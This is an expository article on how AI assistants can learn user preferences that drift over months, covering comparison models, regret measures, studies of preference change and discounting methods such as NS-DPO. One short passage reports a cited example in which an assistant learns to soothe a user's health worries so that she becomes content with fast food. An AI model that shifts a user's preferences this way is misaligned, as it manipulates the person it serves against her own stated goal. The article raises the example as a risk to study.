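# Learning human preferences that drift over a long period of assistance

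## What it means for an assistant to learn preferences that change

Preference learning is the part of machine learning that infers what a person wants from what they say, choose and correct. Chatbots, recommender systems and household robots all depend on it. Most of its methods treat the person's wants as fixed, so each new piece of evidence, though imperfect, should bring the estimate closer to the truth. This is a fair approximation over an afternoon of answering questions but a poor one over months. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026), which tests language models on six months of simulated conversation, starts from the observation that personal assistants now talk with the same user for months, while the user's life changes and their preferences change with it.

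An assistant might plan dinners and trips for one person, Ruth, week after week. It receives requests ("nothing heavy on Thursday"), corrections (she swaps the hotel it booked for a flat with a kitchen) and choices between two options (curry or lasagne tonight). This evidence is indirect. Ruth never lists what she wants in general, and such a list would go out of date as her preferences changed. Researchers already test assistants in similar settings. In *VitaBench 2.0* (2026), a benchmark for agents that serve the same user over a long period, simulated users order food and plan travel while they acquire some preferences, modify others and drop a few. Newman, Paxton and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Linear Models for Fast Online Adaptation in Human-Agent Collaboration*, simulated a household helper that learns from corrections. When the person moves a misplaced object to the right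 shelf, the helper infers that blue things belong at the bottom. They warn that such preferences can drift from one session to the next, and sometimes change entirely.

### Preferences, rewards and comparisons

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, of the form "Ruth prefers X to Y". On the psychological view that now dominates in economics and psychology, the preference is something in Ruth's mind, and her choices are only evidence of it. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences by choices alone. His definition makes it hard to explain how Ruth could pick lasagne by mistake, and an assistant has to allow for such mistakes.

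To calculate with preferences, engineers use a reward function, a rule that gives each outcome a number for how much the person wants it. Asking people for these numbers directly works badly in some domains, where Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) found in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* that people gave comparisons more easily than scores. A pairwise comparison shows which of two options the person prefers, but not how strongly.

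The Bradley-Terry model connects comparisons to rewards. Ernst Zermelo introduced it in 1929 and Bradley and Terry formalised it in 1952, as Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) recount in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*. If option A has reward $r_A$ and option B has reward $r_B$, the chance that the person picks A is

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

This is the logistic function of the difference in reward, which turns any difference into a probability between 0 and 1. If curry has a reward of 2 for Ruth and lasagne has a reward of 1, the model gives her a 73% chance of picking curry. A difference of 3 would give 95%, and no difference would give 50%. Rewards of 12 and 11 would predict the same behaviour as 2 and 1, because only the difference enters the formula. No number of comparisons between the two dishes can therefore show whether Ruth loves both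 or can barely stand either.

Ten dishes form 45 pairs, and the model describes all 45 probabilities with nine free numbers, which suits an assistant that gets a handful of answers a week. But it forces the dishes into one consistent ranking. If Ruth tends to pick curry over lasagne, lasagne over soup and soup over curry, no set of rewards can reproduce her choices, as Fang and colleagues explain with the example of rock-paper-scissors. Engineers mostly accept this limitation. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the main method for fitting chatbots to human judgements, treats Bradley-Terry as the canonical way to learn a reward, with the observed choices as a noisy reflection of something stable underneath.

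### The assumption of one fixed reward

The method of Christiano and colleagues gives a person's answers equal weight, however old they are. Their system showed a person two clips of an agent's behaviour, each a second or two long, and stored which one the person preferred. A neural network then adjusted its predicted rewards until the Bradley-Terry formula reproduced the stored answers as closely as possible, and the agent trained on those predictions. Feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions was enough for Atari games and simulated robot movement. Ignoring the age of answers did no harm in these experiments, because people gave feedback for only half an hour to five hours, and their preferences were unlikely to change in that time.

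The same rule fails for Ruth when her preferences change. Suppose her rewards for curry and lasagne swap after fifty comparisons, and she then answers fifty more. She picks curry in about 73% of the first half and 27% of the second. A single fixed reward function fitted to all hundred answers rates the two dishes equally, as if Ruth were indifferent, though she never was. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2025) describes this failure for language models. Methods that assume stable preferences treat a real change as label noise and weight outdated answers as heavily as recent ones.

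The formula still works if the reward can depend on time, and Son and colleagues write it that way. But if Ruth's reward can take any value at any moment, the assistant can learn nothing about today's reward from her answer yesterday. There must therefore be some limit on how far the reward can move, and Son and colleagues assume an upper bound on the change.

Assistance games also assume a fixed reward, but in a setting closer to Ruth's. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) defined a game in which a human and a robot both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows what it is. The robot has to infer it from what the human does. Because they share the reward, both benefit when the human teaches and the robot learns, so neither behaviour has to be programmed in. Ruth might turn down an acceptable dinner to show that she has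 gone off cream. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the robot can act optimally using only the current state of the world and its current belief, which assigns a probability to each reward the human might have.

In their definition, the hidden reward parameters are "static", meaning they are drawn at random once, before play begins. A choice Ruth made in January therefore still counts in full in December. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) relaxes this assumption by allowing the human to have a different preference in every round. The assistant sees the human's action and the resulting reward but not the preference. However, the whole sequence of preferences is fixed before the first round, so the assistant's actions cannot change what the human comes to want.

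### Four reasons why a choice can change

Ruth has picked curry over lasagne for months. Tonight she picks lasagne.

Perhaps Ruth has lost her taste for spice. This would be preference drift in the strict sense, a change in what she wants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some authors deny such changes, holding that underlying preferences stay fixed and only surface preferences change. It cites evidence against this view, including the correlation of eating and other behaviour with blood sugar, hormones and age, and the experience of outgrowing childhood pleasures. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) adds reflection and volition to the causes. Ruth may, for example, have decided to eat differently. If her preference has changed, her old answers about spicy food are no longer a good guide to what she wants, and the assistant should stop relying on them.

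Her circumstances may also have changed. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, whether someone prefers a load of wood to a crate of bricks depends on whether she wants to heat a room or build a shelter. If Ruth picks lasagne because her guests dislike chilli, she would always have picked it on such an evening, and her old answers will be right again once the guests go home. The assistant needs to record the occasion and leave its estimate of her tastes unchanged. Extensions of the Bradley-Terry model allow for this by including features of the occasion in each option's reward, but only features the assistant can observe.

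Ruth may also have learned something, perhaps by eating a good lasagne at a friend's house. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies a person who does not yet know how rewarding the options are and learns by trying them. A robot sees which options the person tries but not how well they turn out. The person's choices change as they learn, but the underlying rewards stay the same. If this is why Ruth chose differently, her new choice will last, unlike the one she made for her guests. Nearly everything else the assistant has inferred about her still holds.

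Whether this counts as a changed preference depends on what the reward function assigns values to. If it assigns them to dishes, the value of lasagne has gone up for her. If it assigns them to flavour and effort, her preferences are the same, and she has better information about how to satisfy them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) avoids this distinction by using one parameter for everything that affects how a person evaluates an outcome, including beliefs and emotions.

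Finally, the answer may be noise. With rewards of 2 and 1, Ruth picks lasagne on about 27 evenings in 100 even when nothing has changed. Bradley-Terry noise fades as the gap between the options grows, but some errors, such as misreading the question or tapping the wrong button, do not. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random. For two dishes with a reward gap of 5, this raises the chance of choosing the lower-reward dish from below 1% to between 5% and 6%. An assistant that rewrote its estimate after every such answer would often mistake noise for a change in preference.

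A single lasagne is not enough to tell which of these explanations is right, and even a long record may not be. Li and colleagues point out that the same conversation history can fit several different sequences of preferences. They therefore built their test by sampling a sequence of preferences and then generating conversations from it, instead of using real conversations, so that they knew what had changed and when.

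### Gradual, sudden and recurring drift

Real changes differ in shape, and the shape affects how long old evidence stays useful. Gradual drift moves a preference in small steps. *PREFER* (2026), which studies a system that tailors summaries of product reviews to the reader, simulates this drift by lowering the weight a reader gives to one aspect of a product at a constant rate while raising the weight on another. Both learners in that experiment lagged behind the change because feedback arrives only after each interaction, and one recovered much less well than the other. If Ruth moved slowly from meat towards vegetables over a year, her choices from the previous month would always be a slightly inaccurate but still useful guide to her current preferences.

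In sudden drift, a preference jumps to a new value at a change point and then stays there. If Ruth has a child, for example, most of what the assistant has inferred about her holidays becomes obsolete in a week. Li and colleagues model preferences as constant between life events. One event can alter several connected preferences at once, since a change of diet also affects which restaurants and outings suit the user. One of their simulated users enjoys Socratic discussion but prefers direct frameworks after becoming a chief executive, and never tells the assistant that this preference has changed.

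*PEARL* (2026) tests its learning method first on instant reversals and then on a drift that slows down, in which 75% of the simulated users change over the first three of ten periods and then stop changing. It leaves out drift that continues indefinitely at a constant rate, arguing that real preferences settle. That is plausible for a change of job or city but less obviously so for ageing, and only long records of real people could test it.

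In recurring drift, an earlier preference returns. *ANACONDA* (Kleine Buening and Saha, 2022), a study of learning from pairwise choices, mentions tastes in films that vary with the season. If Ruth wants soup in November and salad in June, an assistant that discards evidence as it ages will have to relearn her taste for soup every autumn, even though last November's choices were the best guide it had. The distinction between drift and circumstance is less clear here, because an assistant that takes the weather into account could treat the whole cycle as one stable preference.

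### Why static regret misleads

Theorists judge a learner by its regret, the loss it suffers beyond that of some standard of comparison. The usual version is static regret, where the standard is the best single choice held throughout, picked with hindsight:

$$\text{static regret} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t(a_t) - \min_{a} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t(a)$$

Here $a_t$ is the learner's choice in round $t$, $\ell_t(a)$ is the loss that choice $a$ would cause in that round, and $T$ is the number of rounds. This standard is demanding when the preference doesn't change, because the best single choice is then right in every round.

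Suppose a person prefers A for 500 rounds and B for the next 500, with a loss of 1 for each wrong option. A learner starts with A and then always offers whatever the person has preferred most often so far. It makes no mistakes in the first half but is wrong in every round of the second, because even before round 1,000 the record stands at 500 for A and 499 for B. Its total loss is 500. Always offering A, or always offering B, would also have given a loss of 500, so the learner's static regret is zero, even though at one dinner a day it would have offered Ruth the wrong one for more than sixteen months.

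Kleine Buening and Saha use an example of the same form, with a preference that flips halfway, to argue that any fixed standard becomes meaningless once preferences move. This is slightly too strong, because a learner that noticed the flip after ten mistakes would have a static regret of minus 490, so the measure does rank the better learner higher. But the usual guarantee on static regret is too weak. Theorists typically prove that static regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, and here a learner that is useless for half the period easily satisfies that condition. Measures built for change count all 500 mistakes. Dynamic regret compares the learner with a sequence of choices that may itself change, while adaptive regret takes the worst static regret over any stretch of consecutive rounds.

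### Following drift, recognising it and not causing it

An assistant in Ruth's kitchen has three problems to solve. One is tracking drift, which means keeping its estimate of her preferences current when most of the answers it has are out of date and only a few are recent.

The assistant has to recognise drift and tell a real change in preference from a request made for a guest, a newly discovered preference or a mistake. Asking the user before acting is an obvious remedy, but it is unreliable on its own when preferences drift, because the assistant needs a reason to ask. In an example from *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026), an assistant with an empty memory asks Avery to name a favourite drink. Once it has stored the answer, nothing prompts it to ask again, so it can keep fetching herbal tea after Avery's favourite has changed to coffee.

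The assistant also has to avoid causing the drift. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people partly construct their preferences through interaction, so an assistant helps produce the signals it learns from. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily. An assistant trained for her future satisfaction can learn to soothe her worries about health rather than keep encouraging better habits, leaving her content with fast food. They model such situations as a dynamic-reward decision process, in which the assistant's actions can change the person's reward function.

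## How often and how far people's everyday preferences change

The faster Ruth's tastes change, the harder it is for an assistant to keep up. If they shifted once in ten years, it could treat them as fixed and lose little, but if they shifted every two weeks, most of its record would be out of date. Psychologists have tracked broad personality traits over years, but those studies don't cover the preferences an assistant handles daily, such as how spicy dinner should be or how crowded a restaurant can get. Li and colleagues therefore ran a study to set the rate of change for their simulated users, and released the data.

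### Ratings before and after a planned event

The study followed 160 people for 13 weeks. In seven surveys, about two weeks apart, they rated 52 everyday preferences on a seven-point scale. Some were concrete, such as spiciness, crowds and hard exercise, while others concerned values, such as taking risks, planning ahead or helping others at personal cost. In each survey they also described something new they planned to do in the next two weeks, picked six of their preferences it might affect, and rated those. At the next survey they reported whether the event had happened and rated the same six again. In all, they gave 83,024 ratings and 960 reports on planned events.

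Li and colleagues counted an event as changing a person's preferences if two to five of the six ratings moved by at least three points. Of the 470 past or ongoing events with complete ratings, 17.5% met this standard (95% confidence interval 13.2% to 21.9%). The ratings that moved changed by 3.64 points on average, more than half the length of the scale. These figures cover preferences that participants thought the event might affect. The rate is probably lower for a preference picked at random from the 52, but the paper gives no figure.

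The three-point threshold matters a great deal, as the results for other thresholds show.

| Smallest move counted | Share of events that qualify | Average size of the moves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 69.6% | 1.57 points |
| 2 points | 45.7% | 2.60 points |
| 3 points | 17.5% | 3.64 points |
| 4 points | 6.6% | 4.45 points |

Whatever the threshold, the moves that exceed it average about half a point more than the threshold itself. The figure of 3.64 points therefore mostly reflects the choice of threshold and is a poor guide to how far preferences usually move. Picking out large moves after the fact also exaggerates their size. A move is more likely to exceed the threshold when chance pushes the rating in the same direction as the real change, and the part due to chance would tend to disappear if the person rated again the next day.

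The 17.5% has a related problem, because some events would have qualified even if nobody's preferences had changed. Suppose each rating has a chance $p$ of moving three points or more through noise alone, independently of the other five. The chance that two to five of the six do so is

$$1-(1-p)^6-6p(1-p)^5-p^6$$

If $p$ is 5%, about 3% of events qualify by accident, and if it is 10%, about 11% do. At 13%, noise could produce the whole result. The two-week gap between surveys does little to rule this out. According to *An investigation of the convergent validity and test–retest reliability* (2025), psychologists usually check a measure's consistency by repeating it after 7 to 14 days, which makes sense only if people change little in that time.

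Independent noise alone does not explain all the data, though. An average of 2.61 ratings moved in the qualifying events, compared with the 2.2 or so expected from independent noise at 13%. Large moves tended to occur together, which could be because one event changed several connected preferences or because a few participants answered carelessly on certain days. Attention checks catch only some careless answers.

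Some planned events were delayed or cancelled, and these could serve as a comparison. If large moves were nearly as common after a cancelled trip as after a completed one, the trips themselves would explain very little. The comparison would be imperfect, because whatever made Ruth cancel a trip might also change what she wants, but it would be much better than none. Li and colleagues left delayed and cancelled events out of their estimate and report no rate for them, but the released data include these events, so other researchers can calculate one.

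The participants also predicted their own ratings up to twelve weeks ahead. Economists have argued that people underestimate how much their tastes will change, a pattern known as projection bias. If so, asking Ruth in January what she will want in June would give the assistant too little warning of drift. Comparing the participants' predictions with their later ratings would test this directly, but Li and colleagues don't report how accurate the predictions were.

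The sample was unusual. Of the 160 participants, 159 were aged 18 to 39, 80% were single, and 87% worked in data annotation or AI training. People who rate things for a living may give more consistent ratings than Ruth would, or they may be more likely to rush through a survey.

### What people click on

*PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) looked at behaviour instead of ratings. It used more than a million interactions with social media posts, from 200 user histories covering 30 days, to track how each user's engagement with each category of content rose and fell. Of 1,554 sustained trajectories, 77% were "reinforced", meaning that the user kept returning to the category. About a fifth changed noticeably within the month: 13% were fading, 8% were growing into a new interest, and 1% were short bursts.

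Engagement is weaker evidence of a preference than a direct rating, because it also depends on what the platform shows. Ruth's interest in baking will seem to fade if her feed stops offering baking videos, and will seem to grow if she watches one and the feed then offers more. Jiang and colleagues list trends, mood, algorithmic exposure and habitual scrolling among the possible causes of engagement. Nearly 64% of their events are skips, and someone may skip a post because she dislikes it or because she is in a hurry.

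The 200 histories belong to synthetic users. To protect privacy, the dataset behind the benchmark pools the records of about ten people with similar interests and samples from the pool to create these users. If one of the ten gives up running altogether but others continue, the pooled history may still show a stable interest in running. Sampling could also produce a rise or fall in interest that no single person experienced. The 77% is a sign that many interests last longer than a month, but it isn't an estimate of how often one person's preferences stay the same.

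### Asking the same question twice

Researchers can measure noise in people's answers by repeating a question before the person has had much time to change. This noise has long been a problem for engineers who build recommender systems, because people rate the same film differently on different occasions. *The Magic Barrier Revisited* (2017) discusses how this may limit the accuracy of any system that predicts their ratings.

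The problem is at least as bad for the comparisons used to train assistants. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of assistant replies, then judged the same pairs again three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same reply again 73.9% of the time if they had called it much better, and 58.6% of the time (17 out of 29) if they had called it slightly better. Because the second sample is so small, the true rate for slight preferences could plausibly be anywhere from about 41% to 74%. Few people change what they want from a chatbot in three days, so most of this inconsistency is presumably noise. The lower rate for slight preferences fits the Bradley-Terry model, which predicts less consistent choices between options that people value more equally.

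In a much larger test, *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), people chose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, given facts such as how many children each patient supports and how long each has waited. The analysis covers 404 people who completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Each session had 60 comparisons, including the same six scenarios shown twice each. On average, participants departed from their own usual answer to a repeated scenario 6% to 20% of the time, and did so more often when the choice involved more trade-offs. At 20%, two randomly picked answers from the same participant to the same scenario would disagree up to 32% of the time.

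To look for drift beyond random variation, the researchers also fitted a separate model to each participant's answers in each session, then checked how often the models from two sessions made the same predictions. Agreement fell only slightly as the gap between sessions grew (rank correlation −0.12). Some participants relied on fewer facts about the patients as the sessions went on. Others kept much the same approach but applied it inconsistently. The 153 participants who were less stable than the median on both measures were the hardest to predict, and for them a model trained on one session usually made more mistakes the further ahead it had to predict.

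Even this much data wasn't enough to determine why people changed. The participants who simplified their approach may have grown tired or worked out what mattered to them. Keswani and colleagues argue that an AI system should ignore a change caused by tiredness and follow one that reflects what matters to the person, but that it cannot tell the two apart from choices alone.

People may judge the same thing inconsistently because they have no stable preference about it. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examines cases in which one annotator judged the same or very similar content differently. Of these inconsistent cases, it classes 57% as "non-attitudes", where the content gave no plausible basis for a stable preference. Another 32% involved preferences that people constructed while answering, typically because they could reasonably judge the content in more than one way. One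 annotator scored a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 points on one occasion and 54 on another. Another 9% came from apparent confusion about the task. If Ruth has no real preference between two brands of rice, a switch from one to the other isn't evidence that her preferences have drifted.

Repeated judgements are sometimes more stable than this. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two texts were, then rated the same pairs again after a substantial delay with the order of the texts reversed, and their answers were highly stable. If people rated their everyday tastes that consistently, noise would explain less of the 17.5%. But similarity is probably easier to judge consistently than liking, because the texts contain everything needed to judge it.

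### Slow change over years

Research on willingness to take risks covers much longer periods. Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, combined 358 measures of risk preference from 579,114 people, with gaps of up to 20 years between answers. To separate noise from real change, they modelled the correlation between answers given $t$ years apart as

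$$r(t) = \text{rel} \times \bigl(1 - c\,(1 - s^{t})\bigr)$$

The reliability, rel, is the share of the variation between people that isn't random error. The share of this reliable variation that can change is $c$, and $s$ describes how much of the changeable part carries over from one year to the next. When $t$ is zero, nobody has had time to change, so the correlation equals the reliability. Any shortfall from 1 at that point is random error, and the further decline as $t$ grows is real change.

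Questions about how willing people are to take risks had a reliability of 0.61 (95% interval 0.52 to 0.70). Reports of how often people do risky things had a reliability of 0.60 (0.42 to 0.78), varying by topic from 0.91 for smoking to 0.18 for ethical risks. Behavioural tasks, such as choosing between lotteries, had a reliability of only 0.25 (0.17 to 0.34). An assistant that inferred Ruth's appetite for risk from a few such choices would mistake a lot of noise for drift.

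These figures make the noise explanation for the planned-event study more plausible. If its ratings had a reliability of 0.61 and a standard deviation of 1.7 points across people, noise alone would move nearly 10% of ratings by three points or more, enough for about 11% of events to qualify. This calculation is rough because the standard deviation is a guess, and a liking for spicy food may be easier to report consistently than a willingness to take risks.

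Combining many answers gives a steadier measure of preference. *Brain–Behavior Associations for Risk Taking Depend on the Measures Used* describes a general score for risk preference based on 39 measures. Among 109 people who took the measures twice, six months apart, the two scores correlated at 0.85. Any remaining noise lowers that correlation, so people's ranking by underlying preference was probably even more stable.

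Real change builds up over longer periods. Bagaïni and colleagues found that correlations fell substantially as more time passed between answers. People's ratings of their own willingness to take risks were most stable in middle age, so an assistant might expect somewhat faster drift in a user of 25 than in one of 50. A change that everyone shares may also not show up in correlations. If all the participants became equally more cautious with age, their ranking would stay the same and the correlation would not fall.

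### Rates to expect over months of assistance

The study by Li and colleagues is the best starting point for estimating how often new experiences change everyday preferences, but its results need correcting for noise. If noise moves 5% to 10% of ratings by three points or more, and every real change clears the threshold, then about 7% to 15% of new experiences bring a large change in several preferences. Sampling error widens this range to between 2% and 19%. Participants averaged about one counted experience a month. At that pace, Ruth would go through such a change roughly every seven to fourteen months, and two or three of the six preferences tied to the event would move. An assistant that serves her for half a year should expect fewer than one such change on average. The rate could be higher in a year when she moves house or has a child, but a quiet year could bring fewer changes because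 the study asked everyone to plan something new every fortnight.

Broad dispositions such as caution drift more slowly, and evidence about them should stay useful for many months. Interest in particular topics may change much faster. In the engagement data, up to a fifth of such interests seem to rise or fade within a month, though the feed probably causes part of that change.

Inconsistent answers are far more common than any of these changes. Suppose Ruth chooses dinner every night and departs from her usual choice 6% to 20% of the time, as participants did in the kidney scenarios. In the seven to fourteen months between real changes, she would give the assistant between 13 and 85 answers that could be mistaken for a change of taste.

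## Giving recent evidence more weight than old

The usual approach is to give each of Ruth's answers less weight as it ages. This is a compromise between following every new answer, which would make the assistant react to noise, and averaging her whole record, which would keep it acting on the tastes she had last spring.

Suppose Ruth rates after each dinner how spicy she would have liked it, from one to seven. Her answer on night $t$ is $y_t = x_t + \text{noise}$, where $x_t$ is what she really wants and the noise has variance $s^2$. The assistant has to estimate tonight's $x_t$ from answers that mostly describe earlier nights.

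### Windows, discounts and restarts

A sliding window averages the last $W$ answers and ignores the rest. Exponential discounting keeps every answer but multiplies its weight by a discount factor $g$, a number between 0 and 1, whenever a newer answer arrives. The assistant only has to store one running estimate $m$, which it updates by

$$m_t = g\,m_{t-1} + (1-g)\,y_t$$

With $g = 0.9$, the newest answer gets 10% of the weight, the one before it 9% and the next 8.1%. The memory, $N = 1/(1-g)$, is roughly the average age of the evidence behind the estimate. Here it is 10 answers.

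After a sudden change, the discounted average corrects faster at first, but the window finishes correcting sooner. Fourteen answers after the change, a discounted average with a memory of 14 still has about 35% of the original error, and a window of 28 answers has half. After 28 answers, the window has none of the original error, while the discounted average still has 13%.

A restart deletes the whole record of past answers, either on a schedule or when predictions go badly wrong. This is right when preferences change suddenly, because the old answers are then only misleading. But a restart at the wrong moment leaves the assistant with a single noisy answer the next day, so restarting requires a reliable test for change points.

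### How long the memory should be

A long memory averages out more noise but relies on older evidence. Under exponential discounting, an answer that is $j$ steps old has weight $(1-g)g^j$. The noise in the estimate has a variance of $s^2$ times the sum of the squared weights:

$$s^2 \sum_{j=0}^{\infty} (1-g)^2 g^{2j} = s^2\,\frac{1-g}{1+g} = \frac{s^2}{2N-1} \approx \frac{s^2}{2N}$$

If Ruth's preference moves by $d$ in the same direction at every step, the estimate lags behind by $d$ times the average age of the evidence, or about $dN$. The expected squared error is therefore

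$$E(N) \approx \frac{s^2}{2N} + (dN)^2$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $2d^2N = s^2/(2N^2)$, so the best memory is

$$N = \left(\frac{s^2}{4d^2}\right)^{1/3}$$

Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of one point. If Ruth's taste moves by 0.01 points a night, or nearly four points a year, the best memory is about 14 answers and the typical error is 0.24 points. If it moves ten times more slowly, the best memory is about 63 answers and the typical error falls to 0.11 points. Because of the cube root, the best memory grows only about 4.5 times when the drift slows tenfold.

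Under steady drift, an assistant that doesn't know how fast preferences are changing should lean towards forgetting too fast. Using a memory of 63 when the right one is 14 makes the squared error about seven times larger than necessary, while using 14 when the right one is 63 makes it about three times larger.

A sliding window of $2N$ answers has almost the same noise and the same lag as a discounted average with memory $N$, so the choice between them matters less than the length of the window or memory.

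A learner should use a longer memory for pairwise comparisons than for ratings, because each comparison carries less information. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a choice between two dishes whose rewards differ by 1 is about as informative as a direct measurement of that difference with a noise variance of 5. If the difference drifts by 0.01 per comparison, the best memory length rises from 14 to about 23.

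The study of planned events suggests that Ruth's everyday tastes may change in occasional large jumps, perhaps one every seven to fourteen months, rather than drift steadily. If a preference jumps by $J$ once every $L$ answers, the lag contributes about $J^2N/(2L)$ to the average squared error, and the best memory becomes $s\sqrt{L}/J$. With nightly answers and jumps of 3.64 points, the best memory is only four to six answers. A memory that short leaves a typical error of about 0.3 points during the months when nothing changes, whereas a plain average of 100 answers would reduce it to 0.1. No discount factor is therefore a good substitute for detecting the jumps when they are rare and large.

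### The Kalman filter

The Kalman filter calculates how much weight a new answer deserves instead of fixing it in advance. It assumes that the preference takes a random step each night, up or down, with variance $q$. The assistant keeps both an estimate $m$ and a variance $V$ that measures its uncertainty. Before each new answer it adds one night's possible movement to the uncertainty, so that $P = V + q$. It then moves the estimate part of the way towards the answer:

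$$K = \frac{P}{P+s^2}, \qquad m_{\text{new}} = m + K\,(y - m), \qquad V_{\text{new}} = (1-K)\,P$$

The weight $K$ is large when the assistant is unsure of the preference and small when the answers are noisy. After many nightly answers the uncertainty settles, because each answer removes as much of it as each night adds. The amount removed is $KP$, so $KP = q$, which gives

$$P = \frac{q + \sqrt{q^2 + 4qs^2}}{2}$$

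If the step variance is 1% of the noise variance, say $s^2 = 1$ and $q = 0.01$, the formula gives $P \approx 0.105$ and $K \approx 0.105/1.105 \approx 0.095$, so the newest answer gets about 9.5% of the weight. From then on the filter is the same as exponential discounting with $g \approx 0.905$, which has a memory of about 10.5 answers.

The filter has an advantage over simple discounting when evidence arrives irregularly. If Ruth goes away and misses 14 dinners, her taste has had 15 nights to change before her next answer. The filter's uncertainty has grown over that time, so it gives that answer about 20% of the weight instead of 9.5%. Simple discounting by number of answers would give it the same weight as any other new answer. The filter also gives the first few answers from a new user far more weight than later ones.

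The filter adapts slowly to sudden changes. With $q = 0.01$, a typical nightly step is a tenth of a point, so a jump of three points is practically impossible under the filter's assumptions. It treats the first surprising answer mostly as noise and needs about seven answers to close half the gap. The filter also assumes numerical readings with bell-shaped noise, so an assistant that only observes choices between dishes has to use an approximation.

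Online logistic regression is a simpler way to learn from choices. After each choice, the learner adjusts its reward parameters slightly to make that choice more likely. With a fixed step size, old choices gradually lose their influence, much as they do under discounting. Newman and colleagues used this method for their simulated household helper, with good starting values from a larger neural network. It performed about as well as a large network retrained during the task and used a fraction of the computation, whether the simulated preferences stayed fixed or drifted.

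### Discounting old comparisons in language-model training

Son and colleagues brought discounting to the training of language models. Their method, non-stationary direct preference optimisation (NS-DPO), adapts direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairwise comparisons without fitting a separate reward function first. DPO starts from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and treats the change in a response's probability during training as its reward. For a prompt $x$ and response $a$,

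$$r(x,a) = \tau \log \frac{\pi(a \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid x)} + c(x)$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training, and $\tau$ sets how strongly training keeps it near the reference model. The term $c(x)$ is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula, which depends only on the difference between two rewards.

NS-DPO puts a time-dependent reward $r(x,a,t)$ into that formula, where $t$ is the step at which the person answered. The goal is a model that suits the person at the current time $T$. Training fits a single, current reward to all the stored comparisons but discounts the older ones. If $\Delta_i$ is the current reward of the preferred response in comparison $i$ minus that of the rejected one, the loss is

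$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_i g^{\,T-1-t_i}\,\log \frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta_i}}$$

A comparison from the latest step gets full weight. With $g = 0.95$, one from 14 steps earlier gets about half that weight, and one from 50 steps earlier gets about 8%. As $g$ approaches 1, the method approaches ordinary DPO.

To analyse the method, Son and colleagues restrict it to a simpler model with $k$ adjustable parameters. They assume a variation budget $B$, which caps the total distance the true parameters $\theta_t$ move over the period:

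$$\sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \lVert \theta_{t+1} - \theta_t \rVert \le B$$

They then compare each recorded answer with the probability that today's parameters assign to it, and split the difference into two parts. The first is the difference between the answer and its probability under the parameters that held when the person gave it. This part is due purely to chance and produces the learning error, which shrinks as data accumulate. The second is the difference between that old probability and today's, which produces the tracking error. These two errors correspond to $s^2/(2N)$ and $(dN)^2$ in the spice example.

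To balance the two errors they set

$$g = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{B}{kT}}$$

which is a memory of $\sqrt{kT/B}$ steps. In their own synthetic test, eight parameters turned through a right angle during the middle third of 100 steps. The budget works out at about 3.1, the discount factor at about 0.94 and the memory at about 16 steps. The exact value hardly mattered there, since accuracy stayed above 80% for every discount factor from 0.5 to 0.97.

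With this choice, and with $n$ comparisons spread over the whole period, the bound on regret is of order

$$k\,B^{1/2}\,n^{-1/4}$$

apart from logarithmic factors. Regret here means the expected reward that the trained model loses at time $T$ compared with the best model for that moment. Standard methods that assume a fixed reward achieve $n^{-1/2}$. To halve its bound, a method needs four times as much data at that rate but sixteen times as much under the drift bound.

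The bound is weak for long-term assistance because, if Ruth's preferences drift at a constant speed, $B$ grows in proportion to $n$ and $B^{1/2}n^{-1/4}$ increases as data accumulate. The bound shrinks only if the total drift grows more slowly than the square root of the number of comparisons, so her preferences must drift more slowly over time.

The budget also limits how far preferences can move, but not when. Ruth could use all of it by turning vegetarian the day after her last recorded answer. Her data wouldn't reflect the change, so no amount of it could push the regret towards zero, though the bound implies that enough data would. The proof averages the effect of drift over the whole period, which is reasonable when drift is spread evenly but doesn't cover a large recent jump.

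### The tests on Llama-2-7b and what followed

Son and colleagues tested NS-DPO on Llama-2-7b, a small open model from 2023, using three datasets with simulated drift. They measured reward accuracy, the share of unseen comparisons in which the trained model's implicit reward is higher for the currently preferred response (guessing would score 50%).

In one dataset, answers to survey questions moved gradually from typical American opinions to those typical of Germany, Japan or Brazil. NS-DPO scored above 60%, compared with about 55% for the methods without discounting, and the gap reached nearly 10 points. In another dataset, the basis for the labels shifted gradually from helpfulness to safety, and NS-DPO outscored ordinary DPO by more than 10 points. Adding the date to each prompt, so that DPO could in principle learn the trend, made little difference on the survey questions.

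The largest gaps, of up to 20 points, came from sudden changes late in the record. In one series of tests, the labels switched from one automatic judge to another at step 51, 66 or 81 of 100. After a switch at step 81, only a fifth of the training data reflect the new preference. A discount factor of 0.95 gives that fifth about 65% of the total weight, whereas ordinary DPO mostly learns the old preference. Discounting made little difference when the two judges disagreed on 70% of the comparisons or fewer, and it did no harm when there was no switch.

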